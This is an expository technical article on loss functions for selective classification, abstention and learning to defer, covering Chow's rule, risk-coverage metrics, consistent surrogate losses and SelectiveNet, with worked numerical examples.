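# Loss functions for training models to abstain and to rank their answers by reliability

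## Predicting, abstaining and knowing which answers to trust

Selective classification is the area of machine learning that studies models that can decline to classify some inputs. A selective classifier pairs an ordinary classifier, which labels every input however unclear, with a rule that decides whether to give each prediction or abstain. The declined inputs often go to a person. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank whose model scores the clear loan applications and leaves the doubtful ones to a banker.

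A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to minimize a number, the loss, over a set of examples with known labels. The usual loss covers every input and has no term for abstaining. Researchers have therefore designed losses that penalize abstaining, fix the share of inputs to answer, or push the confidence of correct answers above that of wrong ones. The result of training with such a loss may differ from what the loss was designed to achieve. It may be a set of probabilities that a user can trust, a good ranking of answers, or only an abstention rate that someone can adjust.

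In 1957, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out the idea of abstaining for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink, where worn print left some characters ambiguous. He returned to it at IBM in 1970, and the anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) that Chow assumed the underlying probabilities were fully known. They studied what an algorithm can achieve from a finite sample, and made the trade-off between answering more often and making fewer errors central to the subject.

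### Coverage, risk and the threshold

Write f for the predictor and g for the rule, with g(x) = 1 when the model answers input x and g(x) = 0 when it abstains. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use these two quantities:

coverage: φ = E[g(x)]

selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

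Here E is the average over all inputs, and y is the true label. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

In practice, g compares each answer's confidence score with a threshold, and the model abstains when the score is below it. The most common score is the softmax response, which is the largest output of the softmax layer usually found at the end of a neural classifier. This layer turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers, one per class, that sum to one.

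The table lists ten example answers from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk when the threshold is just low enough to accept that answer.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .99 | yes | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | .97 | yes | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | .95 | yes | 30% | 0 |
| 4 | .93 | yes | 40% | 0 |
| 5 | .90 | no | 50% | 1/5 = .200 |
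| 6 | .88 | yes | 60% | 1/6 = .167 |
| 7 | .80 | yes | 70% | 1/7 = .143 |
| 8 | .70 | no | 80% | 2/8 = .250 |
| 9 | .60 | yes | 90% | 2/9 = .222 |
| 10 | .55 | no | 100% | 3/10 = .300 |

The model makes no errors at 40% coverage, one error in seven answers at 70%, and three in ten when it answers everything. A stricter threshold does not always lower the error rate. Going from 70% coverage to 50% discards two correct answers and keeps the confident mistake, so the error rate rises from 14% to 20%. Because the same model can have an error rate of 0 or 30%, an error rate means little without its coverage. A fair test compares two abstaining models at matched coverage, where both answer the same share of inputs.

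Softmax response is the baseline that every specially trained method must beat, because any trained network provides it without extra training. It is a strong baseline. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and uses the variance of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rate was 10% with softmax response and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout. On two sets of smaller images, the methods performed almost equally well. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) later reported that softmax response alone cut the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, from 6.79% at full coverage to 1.05% at 80% and 0.42% at 70%.

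*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) still uses the largest class probability as its score, after a calibration step. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found no clear winner, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

### Chow's rule

Where should the threshold lie? Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs 0, and declining costs c, the abstention cost. Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a given input is correct. Chow's rule is to answer only when p exceeds 1 − c. The proof takes two lines:

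Answering costs (1 − p) · 1 + p · 0 = 1 − p on average, and abstaining costs c.

Answering is therefore cheaper when 1 − p < c, which is to say when p > 1 − c.

Other sets of losses reduce to this one. Relative to a correct answer, Chow divides the extra loss from a rejection by the extra loss from an error, and the quotient is c. If a misread cheque costs $5, an inspection by hand costs 50 cents and a correct reading costs nothing, then c = 0.1 and the machine should read only the characters it is more than 90% sure of. With k classes, the most probable class has a probability of at least 1/k, so the rule never abstains when c exceeds 1 − 1/k, which is one half for two classes.

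With c = .25, the rule sets the threshold for the ten answers at .75. The model answers seven inputs, makes one error and abstains three times, for a total loss of 1 + 3 × .25 = 1.75. Answering all ten inputs would have given a loss of 3.

If p is the true probability that an answer is correct, the rule also guarantees a selective risk of at most c, because each answered input has a probability of error below c. But a network's softmax response is only an estimate of that probability, so the guarantee can fail. With c = .15, the threshold is .85 and the model answers six inputs, one of them wrongly, which gives a selective risk of 17%. Ten answers are too few to judge a model, but any score that overstates p can let through answers that should have been rejected. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off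 between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Many users cannot put a number on the penalty for abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Such users can instead set a limit on selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that both problems lead to the same strategy as the problem with an explicit penalty. The model should choose the label with the smallest expected loss and answer if that loss is below a threshold. If the loss equals the threshold, the model should decide at random with a set probability.

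Their result implies that the strategy only requires a score that ranks inputs in the same order as their true expected loss. The score's actual values don't matter, because one can find the threshold using labelled data. A user who wants to use a penalty c for abstaining directly in Chow's rule also needs the values to be accurate.

### Adjustable, ordered or calibrated

These requirements separate the three things that a loss might deliver.

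An adjustable abstention rate is the easiest property to get. Assigning a random number to each of the ten answers and setting a threshold on those numbers can produce any coverage from 10% to 100%, but the expected selective risk is 30% at every setting. Showing that a method abstains more when someone raises a parameter therefore doesn't show that it lowers selective risk.

Ranking quality is how well the score places correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The better the ranking, the faster the risk falls as the model answers fewer questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv defend softmax response, despite objections to reading softmax outputs as probabilities, because abstention needs only a coherent ranking.

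A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated model may still not rank its answers at all. If each of the ten answers has a confidence of .70 and seven are correct, stated confidence matches accuracy perfectly, but the score does not separate correct answers from wrong ones, and the only possible coverages are 0 and 100%. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), a study of confidence scores for language models used as classifiers, found that GPT-5-nano also gave near-constant confidence.

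Two recent papers reach different but compatible conclusions about calibration and ranking because they mean different things by calibration. According to *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), the largest softmax probability ranks answers in the best possible way if it is strongly calibrated, meaning that it equals the probability of being correct for each individual input. Sorting by it then sorts the answers by their true probability of being correct. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, hold that better calibration in the ordinary sense does not guarantee better ranking. Ordinary calibration requires agreement only on average over all answers with the same stated confidence. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a constant confidence of .70 satisfies this requirement but cannot rank the answers. Standard tests measure ordinary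 calibration.

### Measuring the order and the probabilities

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, as in the last two columns of the table. The area under it, AURC, condenses the curve into one number, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues compute it for n answers as the plain mean of the n selective risks:

AURC = (1/n) · Σ (errors among the i most confident answers) / i, summed over i = 1, …, n

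For the ten answers, this is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + .200 + .167 + .143 + .250 + .222 + .300)/10, or about .128. It estimates the expected selective risk if the required coverage is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

AURC penalizes high-confidence errors far more than low-confidence ones, because an error near the top of the list counts at every later coverage. The error in fifth place adds .085 to the area, the one in eighth place .034 and the one in tenth place .010, so the most confident error accounts for two thirds of the total. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives AURC for unlimited data as an average of the losses, each weighted by −ln(1 − G(s)), where s is the answer's confidence and G(s) is the share of answers with lower confidence. The weight grows without limit towards the top of the ranking.

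An AURC of .128 is hard to judge on its own. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, compares a score with two reference values. An oracle that ranks all seven correct answers first would score .065 here, the best possible with three errors in ten. Random order scores .300 on average, which is the error rate. The relative AURC is (.128 − .065)/(.300 − .065), or about .27, where 0 is the oracle and 1 is chance.

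Conventions also differ. The Pap smear study joins the curve's points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range from 1/n to 1, which would give .126 for the same ten answers. This small difference can matter when comparing a published figure with one's own.

AURC also mixes accuracy with ordering, so a model with fewer errors gets a lower area even if it orders its answers no better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the ordering. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The wrong answer at .90 has four correct answers above it, the one at .70 has six and the one at .55 has all seven, so AUROC = 17/21, or about .81. A random ordering gives .5 on average and a perfect ordering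 gives 1.

Neither measure would change if every confidence were halved, so neither can detect a false probability. For that the usual tool is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

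With a single bin, the ten answers have a mean confidence of .827 and an accuracy of .70, so the ECE is .127. With bins of width .1, each including its upper edge, it is .199. The finer bins expose gaps in opposite directions that cancel in the overall average. For example, the four most confident answers are all correct, but their mean confidence is only .96. Each of the finer bins also holds only one to four answers, so its gap is a noisy estimate. An ECE means little without the number of bins and the sample size.

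Before this measure was introduced, Chow recommended checking the assumptions behind a recogniser by comparing its theoretical error curve with the observed one. If the model's probabilities are true, its error rate at any threshold can be calculated from the rejection rates alone, without finding the actual errors. The ten confidences sum to 8.27, so the expected number of errors at full coverage is 10 − 8.27 = 1.73, but the model made three.

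### Why train for abstention

Thresholding the softmax response needs no new loss, so a new loss is justified only if it does something the threshold doesn't. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue for one using the example of two students preparing for an exam. The exam will have ten questions, one for each topic of the course, and each student must answer exactly five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten. Alice will probably get the higher grade. Similarly, a network that will answer only some of its inputs might do better if it uses its capacity on those inputs than if it learns everything and discards its weaker answers afterwards.

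Alice's advantage depends on study time being short. With enough time, Bob would know the five easy topics as well as she does, and Alice would struggle if the examiner required seven answers instead. Similarly, Franc and colleagues prove that when the true probabilities are known, the classifier that is best on all inputs is also best on any subset the model chooses to answer, so specialised training gains nothing. Any benefit from a new loss must therefore come from the limits of real models, which have finite capacity, learn from finite data and estimate their own reliability imperfectly.

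## Putting a price on abstention

Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is correct, and a model has to learn that from examples. The most direct way to train for abstention is to put the cost c into the loss itself. With f again as the predictor, let r be the rejector, a function whose sign decides whether the model answers. The loss on one example is

L = 1[f(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) > 0] + c · 1[r(x) ≤ 0]

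where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The costs are the same as in Chow's rule. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, call this the 0-1-c loss.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, cannot minimize this loss, because the loss changes only in jumps. In the example of ten answers, with c = .25 and a threshold of .75, the total loss was 1.75. The eighth answer is wrong and has a confidence of .70. Raising that confidence to .74 leaves the total at 1.75, but raising it past .75 increases the total to 2.50. Between jumps the slope is zero, so the gradient gives no direction in which to adjust the parameters.

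Training therefore minimizes a surrogate loss, which has a usable slope. The surrogate is consistent if minimizing it, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, leads to the same decisions as Chow's rule. Several of the papers below call this property calibration. Consistency concerns only decisions, so a model trained with a consistent loss may still give wrong probabilities or rank its answers poorly.

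### A separate rejector

In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, proposed training two functions side by side, each from its own family. The sign of the first, h, gives one of two labels, +1 or −1. The second is the rejector r. One of their surrogates is

max( 1 + (r − y·h)/2, c · (1 − r/(1 − 2c)), 0 )

The first term grows when the model answers wrongly and the second when it abstains. Cortes and colleagues proved that the minimizer follows Chow's rule, and that the lowest expected surrogate loss is 3 − 2c times the lowest expected abstention loss. With c = .25, the factor is 2.5. If the more likely label has a probability of .9, the expected surrogate loss is 2.5 × .1 = .25 for answering and 2.5 × .25 = .625 for abstaining, so the model should answer.

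At this minimum, r is .5 for every input that the model answers and −.75 for every input that it declines. An answer with a 76% chance of being correct gets the same value as one with a 99% chance. The predictor's score also takes only two values on answered inputs, +2.5 and −2.5. The loss therefore gives the right decisions for one value of c, but it doesn't give probabilities or rank the answers.

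Earlier methods trained only the predictor, with no second function, and abstained when its score was close to zero. Cortes and colleagues agree that this is optimal if the predictor is the best possible one, but show that it can fail if the predictor comes from a limited family. In their example, the inputs lie on a line, and the predictor can only cut the line at one point and score each input by its distance from the cut. The model should decline every input to the left of some other point, but thresholding the score always declines an interval centred on the cut, so no threshold gives the right region. If the cut is at 0 and the model should decline everything below −1, it should decline an input at −5 and answer one at 2, yet the input at −5 gets the higher confidence.

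Cortes and colleagues tested the two-function method on seven small datasets. The baseline trains one function with a double hinge loss and abstains when its output is close to zero. With c = .25, the two-function method had a lower abstention loss on six datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on five. The two methods abstained at very different rates. On *pima*, a set of medical records, the two-function method declined 70% of inputs and the baseline 5.5%. The researchers therefore also moved the baseline's threshold until both methods declined the same share. The two-function method then had an error rate of 4.3% on *pima*, compared with 11.2% for the baseline, and 3.0% on *skin*, compared with 13.5%.

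The matched figure for one dataset, *australian*, looks wrong. The baseline made about 7 errors per 100 inputs when it declined 13.6% of them. Declining 17.2% would leave about 83 answers with at most the same number of errors, so the error rate could not exceed about 8.5%. The reported rate is 34.9%. The other results support a separate rejector for small models of this type. The argument is weaker for a large network, which comes closer to representing any function.

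### Why more than two classes are harder

Ni and colleagues met an obstacle when they tried to extend the two-function design to k classes. Chow's rule depends only on the probability of the most likely class. With two classes, that probability determines the other, but with more classes the remaining probability can belong to one class or be spread over many, and natural surrogates depend on how it is distributed.

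Their example with exponential functions shows how. Give each class a score g, and let α and β be positive constants that set the strength of the rejector. The loss is

e^(αr) · Σ e^(−α(g_y − g_y′)) + c · e^(−βr), summed over the wrong classes y′

For an input with class probabilities p, the best class scores reduce the expected value of the sum to

A = (Σ √p_y)² − 1

and the best rejector then answers when A < cβ/α. To agree with Chow's rule, A would have to equal cβ/α whenever the top probability is exactly 1 − c. But A is smallest when one rival holds all the remaining probability and largest when the k − 1 rivals share it equally. These two extremes give the two conditions of Ni and colleagues:

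β/α = 2√((1 − c)/c)

β/α = (k − 2) + 2√((k − 1)(1 − c)/c)

For k = 2 the conditions are the same, and they give the two-class result that *Boosting with Abstention* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) had already proved. For ten classes and c = .2, β/α would have to equal both 4 and 20. If it is 4, the model abstains on an input whose top class has a probability of .9 and whose other nine classes share the rest equally, because A is 2.6, above the limit of .8. If it is 20, the model answers an input on which two classes have a probability of .5 each, because A is 1, below the limit of 4. Chow's rule would answer the first input and abstain on the second.

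The failure also appeared in experiments. On artificial data with eight classes and c = .4, a logistic version of the loss never abstained under one setting of β and abstained on 28.8% of inputs under the other. A thresholded classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) abstained on 17.3%. It also came closest to the lowest possible loss at all three abstention costs tested. On five real datasets, cross-entropy was competitive or better throughout, while on *yeast* the separate rejectors abstained on every test input, even at c = .4.

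Ni and colleagues also proved that cross-entropy with Chow's threshold is consistent for any c below one half:

½ · (excess abstention loss)² ≤ excess cross-entropy

If a network's cross-entropy is within 0.005 of the lowest value any model could reach, its abstention loss is within 0.1 of its own minimum. The penalty c for abstaining does not appear in the training loss, so the same trained network can be used for every value of c. Any specialized abstention loss has to improve on this cross-entropy baseline.

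Ni and colleagues left open whether a consistent loss for a separate rejector exists when there are more than two classes. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives three such losses. It shows that the lowest expected value of the classification part must depend only on the top class probability. The mean absolute error, 1 − s_y, where s_y is the softmax output for the correct class, meets this condition. Its expected value, 1 − Σ p_y s_y, is lowest when the softmax assigns probability 1 to the most probable class. The minimum is then 1 minus the top class probability, as required. But the softmax response at that minimum is 1 for every input, so it no longer indicates reliability.

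All three losses are awkward to train. The mean absolute error is hard to optimize, the second loss does not fit with softmax and the third is not convex. Mao and colleagues therefore also proposed training in two stages. The first trains a classifier with cross-entropy, and the second keeps it fixed and trains only the rejector, for example with

1[f(x) ≠ y] · e^(r) + c · e^(−r)

If w is the probability that the fixed classifier is wrong on an input, the expected loss is w·e^(r) + c·e^(−r), which is lowest at r = ½ ln(c/w). This is positive exactly when w < c, as Chow's rule requires. With c = .2, an input with a 5% chance of error gets r = .69 and one with a 40% chance gets −.35. This rejector ranks every input by its chance of error, unlike the two-valued rejector of *Learning with Rejection*, and the probability itself is w = c·e^(−2r). The second stage needs training examples that the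 classifier gets wrong. Without them, the first term is always zero and the rejector learns never to abstain.

The guarantees of Mao and colleagues are also stronger than consistency, which covers only models that can represent any function and only in the limit. Their bounds apply to a particular family of predictors and rejectors, and to a model that has not reached the minimum:

excess abstention loss ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss)

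Here each excess is measured relative to the best member of the family, with an added correction that is zero when the family contains all functions. For the loss based on mean absolute error with n classes, Γ(t) is the larger of 2n√t and nt. With ten classes and a corrected surrogate excess of only .0001, the bound on the abstention loss is .2. A model that declined every input at c = .2 would lose the same amount, so the bound guarantees little about a network of practical quality. If the family is too limited, the correction can also keep the bound above zero however well training goes.

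### An added abstain score

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, took a different route, in which abstaining becomes one more class. The network has a score for each label and one for abstaining, and it abstains when the abstain score is the highest. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, derive the surrogate directly from the abstention loss. Let h be the network's choice and ⊥ the choice to abstain. Since ⊥ is never the true label, abstaining always counts as h ≠ y, and the loss is

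L = 1[h ≠ y] − (1 − c) · 1[h = ⊥]

A correct answer gives 0, a wrong one gives 1, and abstaining gives 1 − (1 − c) = c. Replacing 1[h = ⊥] with 1 − 1[h ≠ ⊥] gives

L = 1[h ≠ y] + (1 − c) · 1[h ≠ ⊥] − (1 − c)

The last term is a constant, so training can ignore it. Each of the other two is an ordinary classification error, with y as the correct class in one and ⊥ in the other. Putting an ordinary classification loss ℓ in place of each gives

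surrogate = ℓ(y) + (1 − c) · ℓ(abstain)

Mozannar and Sontag used cross-entropy for ℓ and proved that the resulting loss is consistent. In 2022, Cao, Cai and colleagues extended the proof to other losses that are consistent for ordinary classification.

With cross-entropy, the minimizer has a simple form. Let q_y and q_⊥ be the softmax outputs for the labels and for abstaining. For an input with true class probabilities p_y, the expected loss is

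−Σ p_y log q_y − (1 − c) log q_⊥

The outputs must sum to 1, and a weighted sum of negative logarithms is then lowest when each output is proportional to its weight. The weights sum to 1 + (1 − c) = 2 − c, so

q_y = p_y/(2 − c) and q_⊥ = (1 − c)/(2 − c)

The denominators are equal, so the abstain score is highest exactly when 1 − c is above every p_y, which is Chow's rule. We can also recover the class probabilities as p_y = q_y/(1 − q_⊥), because 1 − q_⊥ = 1/(2 − c).

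With c = .2, the ideal outputs for three inputs with three classes are:

| True class probabilities | Ideal class scores | Ideal abstain score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| .90, .07, .03 | .500, .039, .017 | .444 | answer |
| .80, .15, .05 | .444, .083, .028 | .444 | tie |
| .50, .30, .20 | .278, .167, .111 | .444 | abstain |

The ideal abstain score is .444 for every input, easy or hard, and acts as a fixed threshold that the top class score has to exceed. In a perfectly trained model, the abstain score therefore can't be used to rank inputs, and the ranking has to come from the class scores.

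The same algebra shows what the added score contributes during training. Write s_y = q_y/(1 − q_⊥) for the recovered class probabilities. The loss splits into two parts:

−log s_y and −log(1 − q_⊥) − (1 − c) log q_⊥

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. The second does not contain the label and only pushes q_⊥ towards its constant value, so the abstain score gets no direct information about which inputs the model gets wrong. The second part can still affect the classifier indirectly, because both parts adjust the same network.

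In a real network q_⊥ varies, and the decision can contradict the recovered probabilities. For example, if c = .2 and the network outputs .60 for q_⊥ and .39 for the top class, the recovered probability of that class is .39/.40 = .975. This is far above the required 1 − c = .8, but the network abstains because .60 is higher than .39. Abstaining only when the recovered probability is below 1 − c avoids this conflict and also lets a user change c without retraining.

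The added score is less flexible than a separate rejector when the functions are simple. Mao and colleagues give an example with two classes in a disc. On one side of a line the labels are random, and on the other side a second line separates the classes perfectly. A linear predictor with a separate linear rejector solves the problem, but an added linear score can't. It would have to exceed the larger of the two class scores on exactly one side of the first line, and the larger of two linear scores is not linear.

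Their neural network experiments compared four methods by average abstention loss over three runs. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added score, Mozannar and Sontag | 1.61% | 4.48% | 10.40% |
| Added score, Cao, Cai and colleagues | 2.16% | 3.62% | 14.99% |
| Separate rejector, trained jointly | 2.22% | 3.64% | 14.99% |
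| Separate rejector, trained in two stages | 0.94% | 3.31% | 9.23% |

Two-stage training was best on all three datasets, although it leaves the classifier unchanged. Which of the two added-score losses did better depended on the dataset. The table has no row for plain softmax response, which Mao and colleagues left out because Cao, Cai and colleagues had already found it weaker. The table therefore compares abstention losses only with each other and does not show whether they are worth using.

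### Deciding without estimating probabilities

A model trained with cross-entropy estimates every class probability, which is more than the decision requires. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that Chow's rule requires knowing only which class is most probable and whether its probability exceeds 1 − c. With c = .2, the decision is the same whether that probability is .88 or .96.

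Their method trains a yes-or-no score g for each class, with the loss

c · φ(g_y) + (1 − c) · Σ φ(−g_y′), summed over the wrong classes y′

where φ is a loss for two-class problems. With c = .2, a wrong yes has a weight of .8 and a wrong no has a weight of .2. For a class with probability p, yes is the cheaper answer when .8 · (1 − p) < .2 · p, that is, when p > .8. No two classes can both pass this test, and the model abstains if none does.

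The hinge and logistic losses are both consistent, but the choice of φ determines what information the scores contain beyond the decision. With the hinge loss, φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z), the ideal score is +1 for every p above .8 and −1 for every p below it, so the decisions are right but the scores do not rank the answers. With the logistic loss, φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), a class with p = .9 ideally gets a score that corresponds to a probability of .18/(.18 + .08) = .69, and reversing the calculation recovers p.

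Using losses that don't estimate probabilities has some advantages. Charoenphakdee and colleagues' method can use such losses, and they found some of these helpful when training labels were wrong or when only positive examples had labels. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) presents a hinge-type loss that needs only log₂(n) functions for n classes, or 10 for 1,024 classes. Ordinary classification with a consistent convex loss needs at least n − 1. The paper's losses work only for c up to one half. Above that, several classes can have a probability greater than 1 − c, and the model has to find the most probable one.

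The disadvantage of these training losses is that they include c, so the model has to be retrained when the cost changes. A model with good probabilities needs only a new threshold.

### Handing cases to an expert

In learning to defer, a declined input goes to a particular expert, who may also be wrong. The model should defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) note in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that ordinary abstention with a fixed cost is a special case, equivalent to deferring to an expert whose accuracy is already known. If the fixed cost is c, that accuracy is 1 − c.

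Mozannar and Sontag designed their loss for this more general problem. If m is the expert's answer, the loss is

−log q_y − 1[m = y] · log q_⊥

The second term counts only when the expert is right. Let a be the probability of that for a given input. It takes the place of 1 − c in the earlier derivation, so the ideal defer score is q_⊥ = a/(1 + a). Setting a = 1 − c gives (1 − c)/(2 − c) again. But a now varies between inputs and nobody knows it in advance, so a user may want to read it off the model:

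a = q_⊥/(1 − q_⊥)

Since a cannot exceed 1, the ideal defer score never exceeds one half. The softmax does not enforce this limit, so a model can give a defer score of .6, which implies that the expert is right with a probability of 1.5.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this happens often. They simulated an expert on CIFAR-10 who was right 75% of the time on five of the classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The trained model's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Even with these values capped at 1, the expected calibration error was 7.58%. Using the defer score itself as the estimate gave errors above 30%. The loss is still consistent, because its exact minimizer gives valid probabilities and correct decisions, but the trained network had not reached that minimizer.

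Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs for each class and for the expert. They estimate the expert's accuracy as 1/(1 + e^(−g_⊥)), where g_⊥ is the network's raw defer score, so the estimate always lies between 0 and 1. Their loss is also consistent, and the calibration error fell to 3.01%. However, the class probabilities no longer have to sum to 1.

Cao and colleagues dispute that softmax is to blame. They proved that the problem affects every loss of the form ℓ(y) + 1[m = y] · ℓ(defer) if ℓ is consistent and treats all its outputs alike. The quantities to estimate differ, because the class probabilities must sum to 1, while the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of them. Cutting off impossible values does not solve the problem, since an estimate of 1 may still be far too high. Their own loss uses a softmax for the classes and a separate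 bounded output for the expert, and is also consistent. All three losses lead to the same ideal decisions, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer the ones with valid probabilities.

A consistent loss can also lead to poor decisions when the model family is limited. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that many earlier deferral losses lack realizable consistency, even with one expert. Without this property, minimizing the loss may not find a predictor and deferral rule that together make no errors, although the family contains such a pair.

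*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) extends these losses to systems that choose among several models. It trains T classifiers, each with its own cost, together with a router that picks one of them for each input. Its hinge loss is consistent, and when the router chooses in a single step, the excess cost is at most T(k − 1) times the excess surrogate loss, where k is the number of classes. With three classifiers and ten classes, that factor is 27. The router outputs a probability for each classifier, but this is not the probability that the classifier is correct. When the surrogate loss is minimized, the router puts all its weight on the classifier with the lowest expected loss, even if another is almost as good.

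## Training for a chosen share of answered cases

The losses in the previous section weigh errors against a penalty for abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed SelectiveNet in 2019 for users who would rather fix the coverage, such as a clinic with staff to review a fifth of its scans. The user picks a target coverage t, and training minimizes the selective risk while keeping coverage at or above t.

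### Three heads and one loss

SelectiveNet has a shared body, a neural network of any type that turns each input into features for three output heads. The prediction head f gives the answer. The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the model answers when this number is above 0.5. The auxiliary head h is also trained to predict the label, but is used only during training.

For a batch of n examples, let ℓᵢ be the prediction head's loss on example i (cross-entropy, if the task is classification) and gᵢ its selection value. Coverage φ is now the average selection value in the batch, and selective risk r is the average loss weighted by the selection values, Σ ℓᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ. The loss for the first two heads is

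selective loss = r + λ · max(0, t − φ)²

The last term is a penalty for falling below the target. Because of the square, a small shortfall costs little and a large one a lot, while coverage above the target costs nothing. The full loss adds the auxiliary head's ordinary average loss over all examples:

L = α · selective loss + (1 − α) · auxiliary loss

Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 without tuning it. They set λ to 32, which they found large enough to keep coverage up throughout training.

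Suppose a batch has four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, and the target is to answer 90% of cases. The first three examples have selection values of 1. The table shows how the selective loss changes as the fourth example's selection value rises.

| Fourth selection value | Coverage | Selective risk | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .775 | .29 | .50 | .79 |
| .42 | .855 | .54 | .06 | .61 |
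| .60 | .900 | .67 | 0 | .67 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | .90 | 0 | .90 |

At a value of .10, the difficult example has little weight and the selective risk is low, but the coverage penalty outweighs this gain. Raising the value to .60 meets the coverage target and lowers the total loss. The total is lowest at about .42, where coverage is still 4.5 points below the target, because closer to the target the penalty falls by less than the selective risk rises.

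Differentiating the selective loss gives the general rule. Raising gᵢ lowers the total whenever

ℓᵢ < r + 2λφ(t − φ)

The right-hand side is the same for every example in the batch, so it acts as a cutoff. Training pushes the selection value towards 1 for examples whose loss is below the cutoff and towards 0 for those above it, and the cutoff moves until coverage is close to the target. Only an example exactly at the cutoff, like the fourth one at .42, settles at a value between 0 and 1.

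### The auxiliary head

When the fourth value is .10, that example has only 3% of the weight in the prediction head's loss. Such a low weight is dangerous early in training, when the features are still poor and chance partly determines which examples have high losses. If the selection head rejects these examples, the body learns little from them, their losses stay high, and the selection head keeps rejecting them. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that without the auxiliary head the network would overfit to the wrong subset of the training data. The auxiliary loss gives each of the four examples 25% of the weight, whatever the selection head does.

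They call this head essential but report no experiment without it. They mention that a very small α gives a poor selective risk, but a small α gives the auxiliary head nearly all the weight, so this result doesn't show what happens when the head is removed.

A later experiment found a smaller effect. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, use SelectiveNet's design for models that predict a number, an interval around it and whether to answer. Removing the auxiliary heads raised the error at 50% coverage by a median of 2.0%. The error rose on 14 of 18 datasets, and the changes ranged from a 37% decrease to a 41% increase. Training does not collapse without the auxiliary heads in this setting.

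### Results on images

On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate SelectiveNet for each target coverage and compared these networks with softmax response from one ordinary network. Both methods had the same error rate at full coverage.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% |

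SelectiveNet's relative gain over softmax response grows as coverage falls, and at 70% coverage it makes about a quarter fewer errors. The absolute difference is small. On the 10,000-image test set, SelectiveNet made about 22 errors in 7,000 answers at that coverage, and softmax response made about 29. The gain was larger on photographs of cats and dogs, where SelectiveNet's error rate at 80% coverage was 0.35%, compared with 0.68% for softmax response. SelectiveNet showed no gain on SVHN at 95% coverage.

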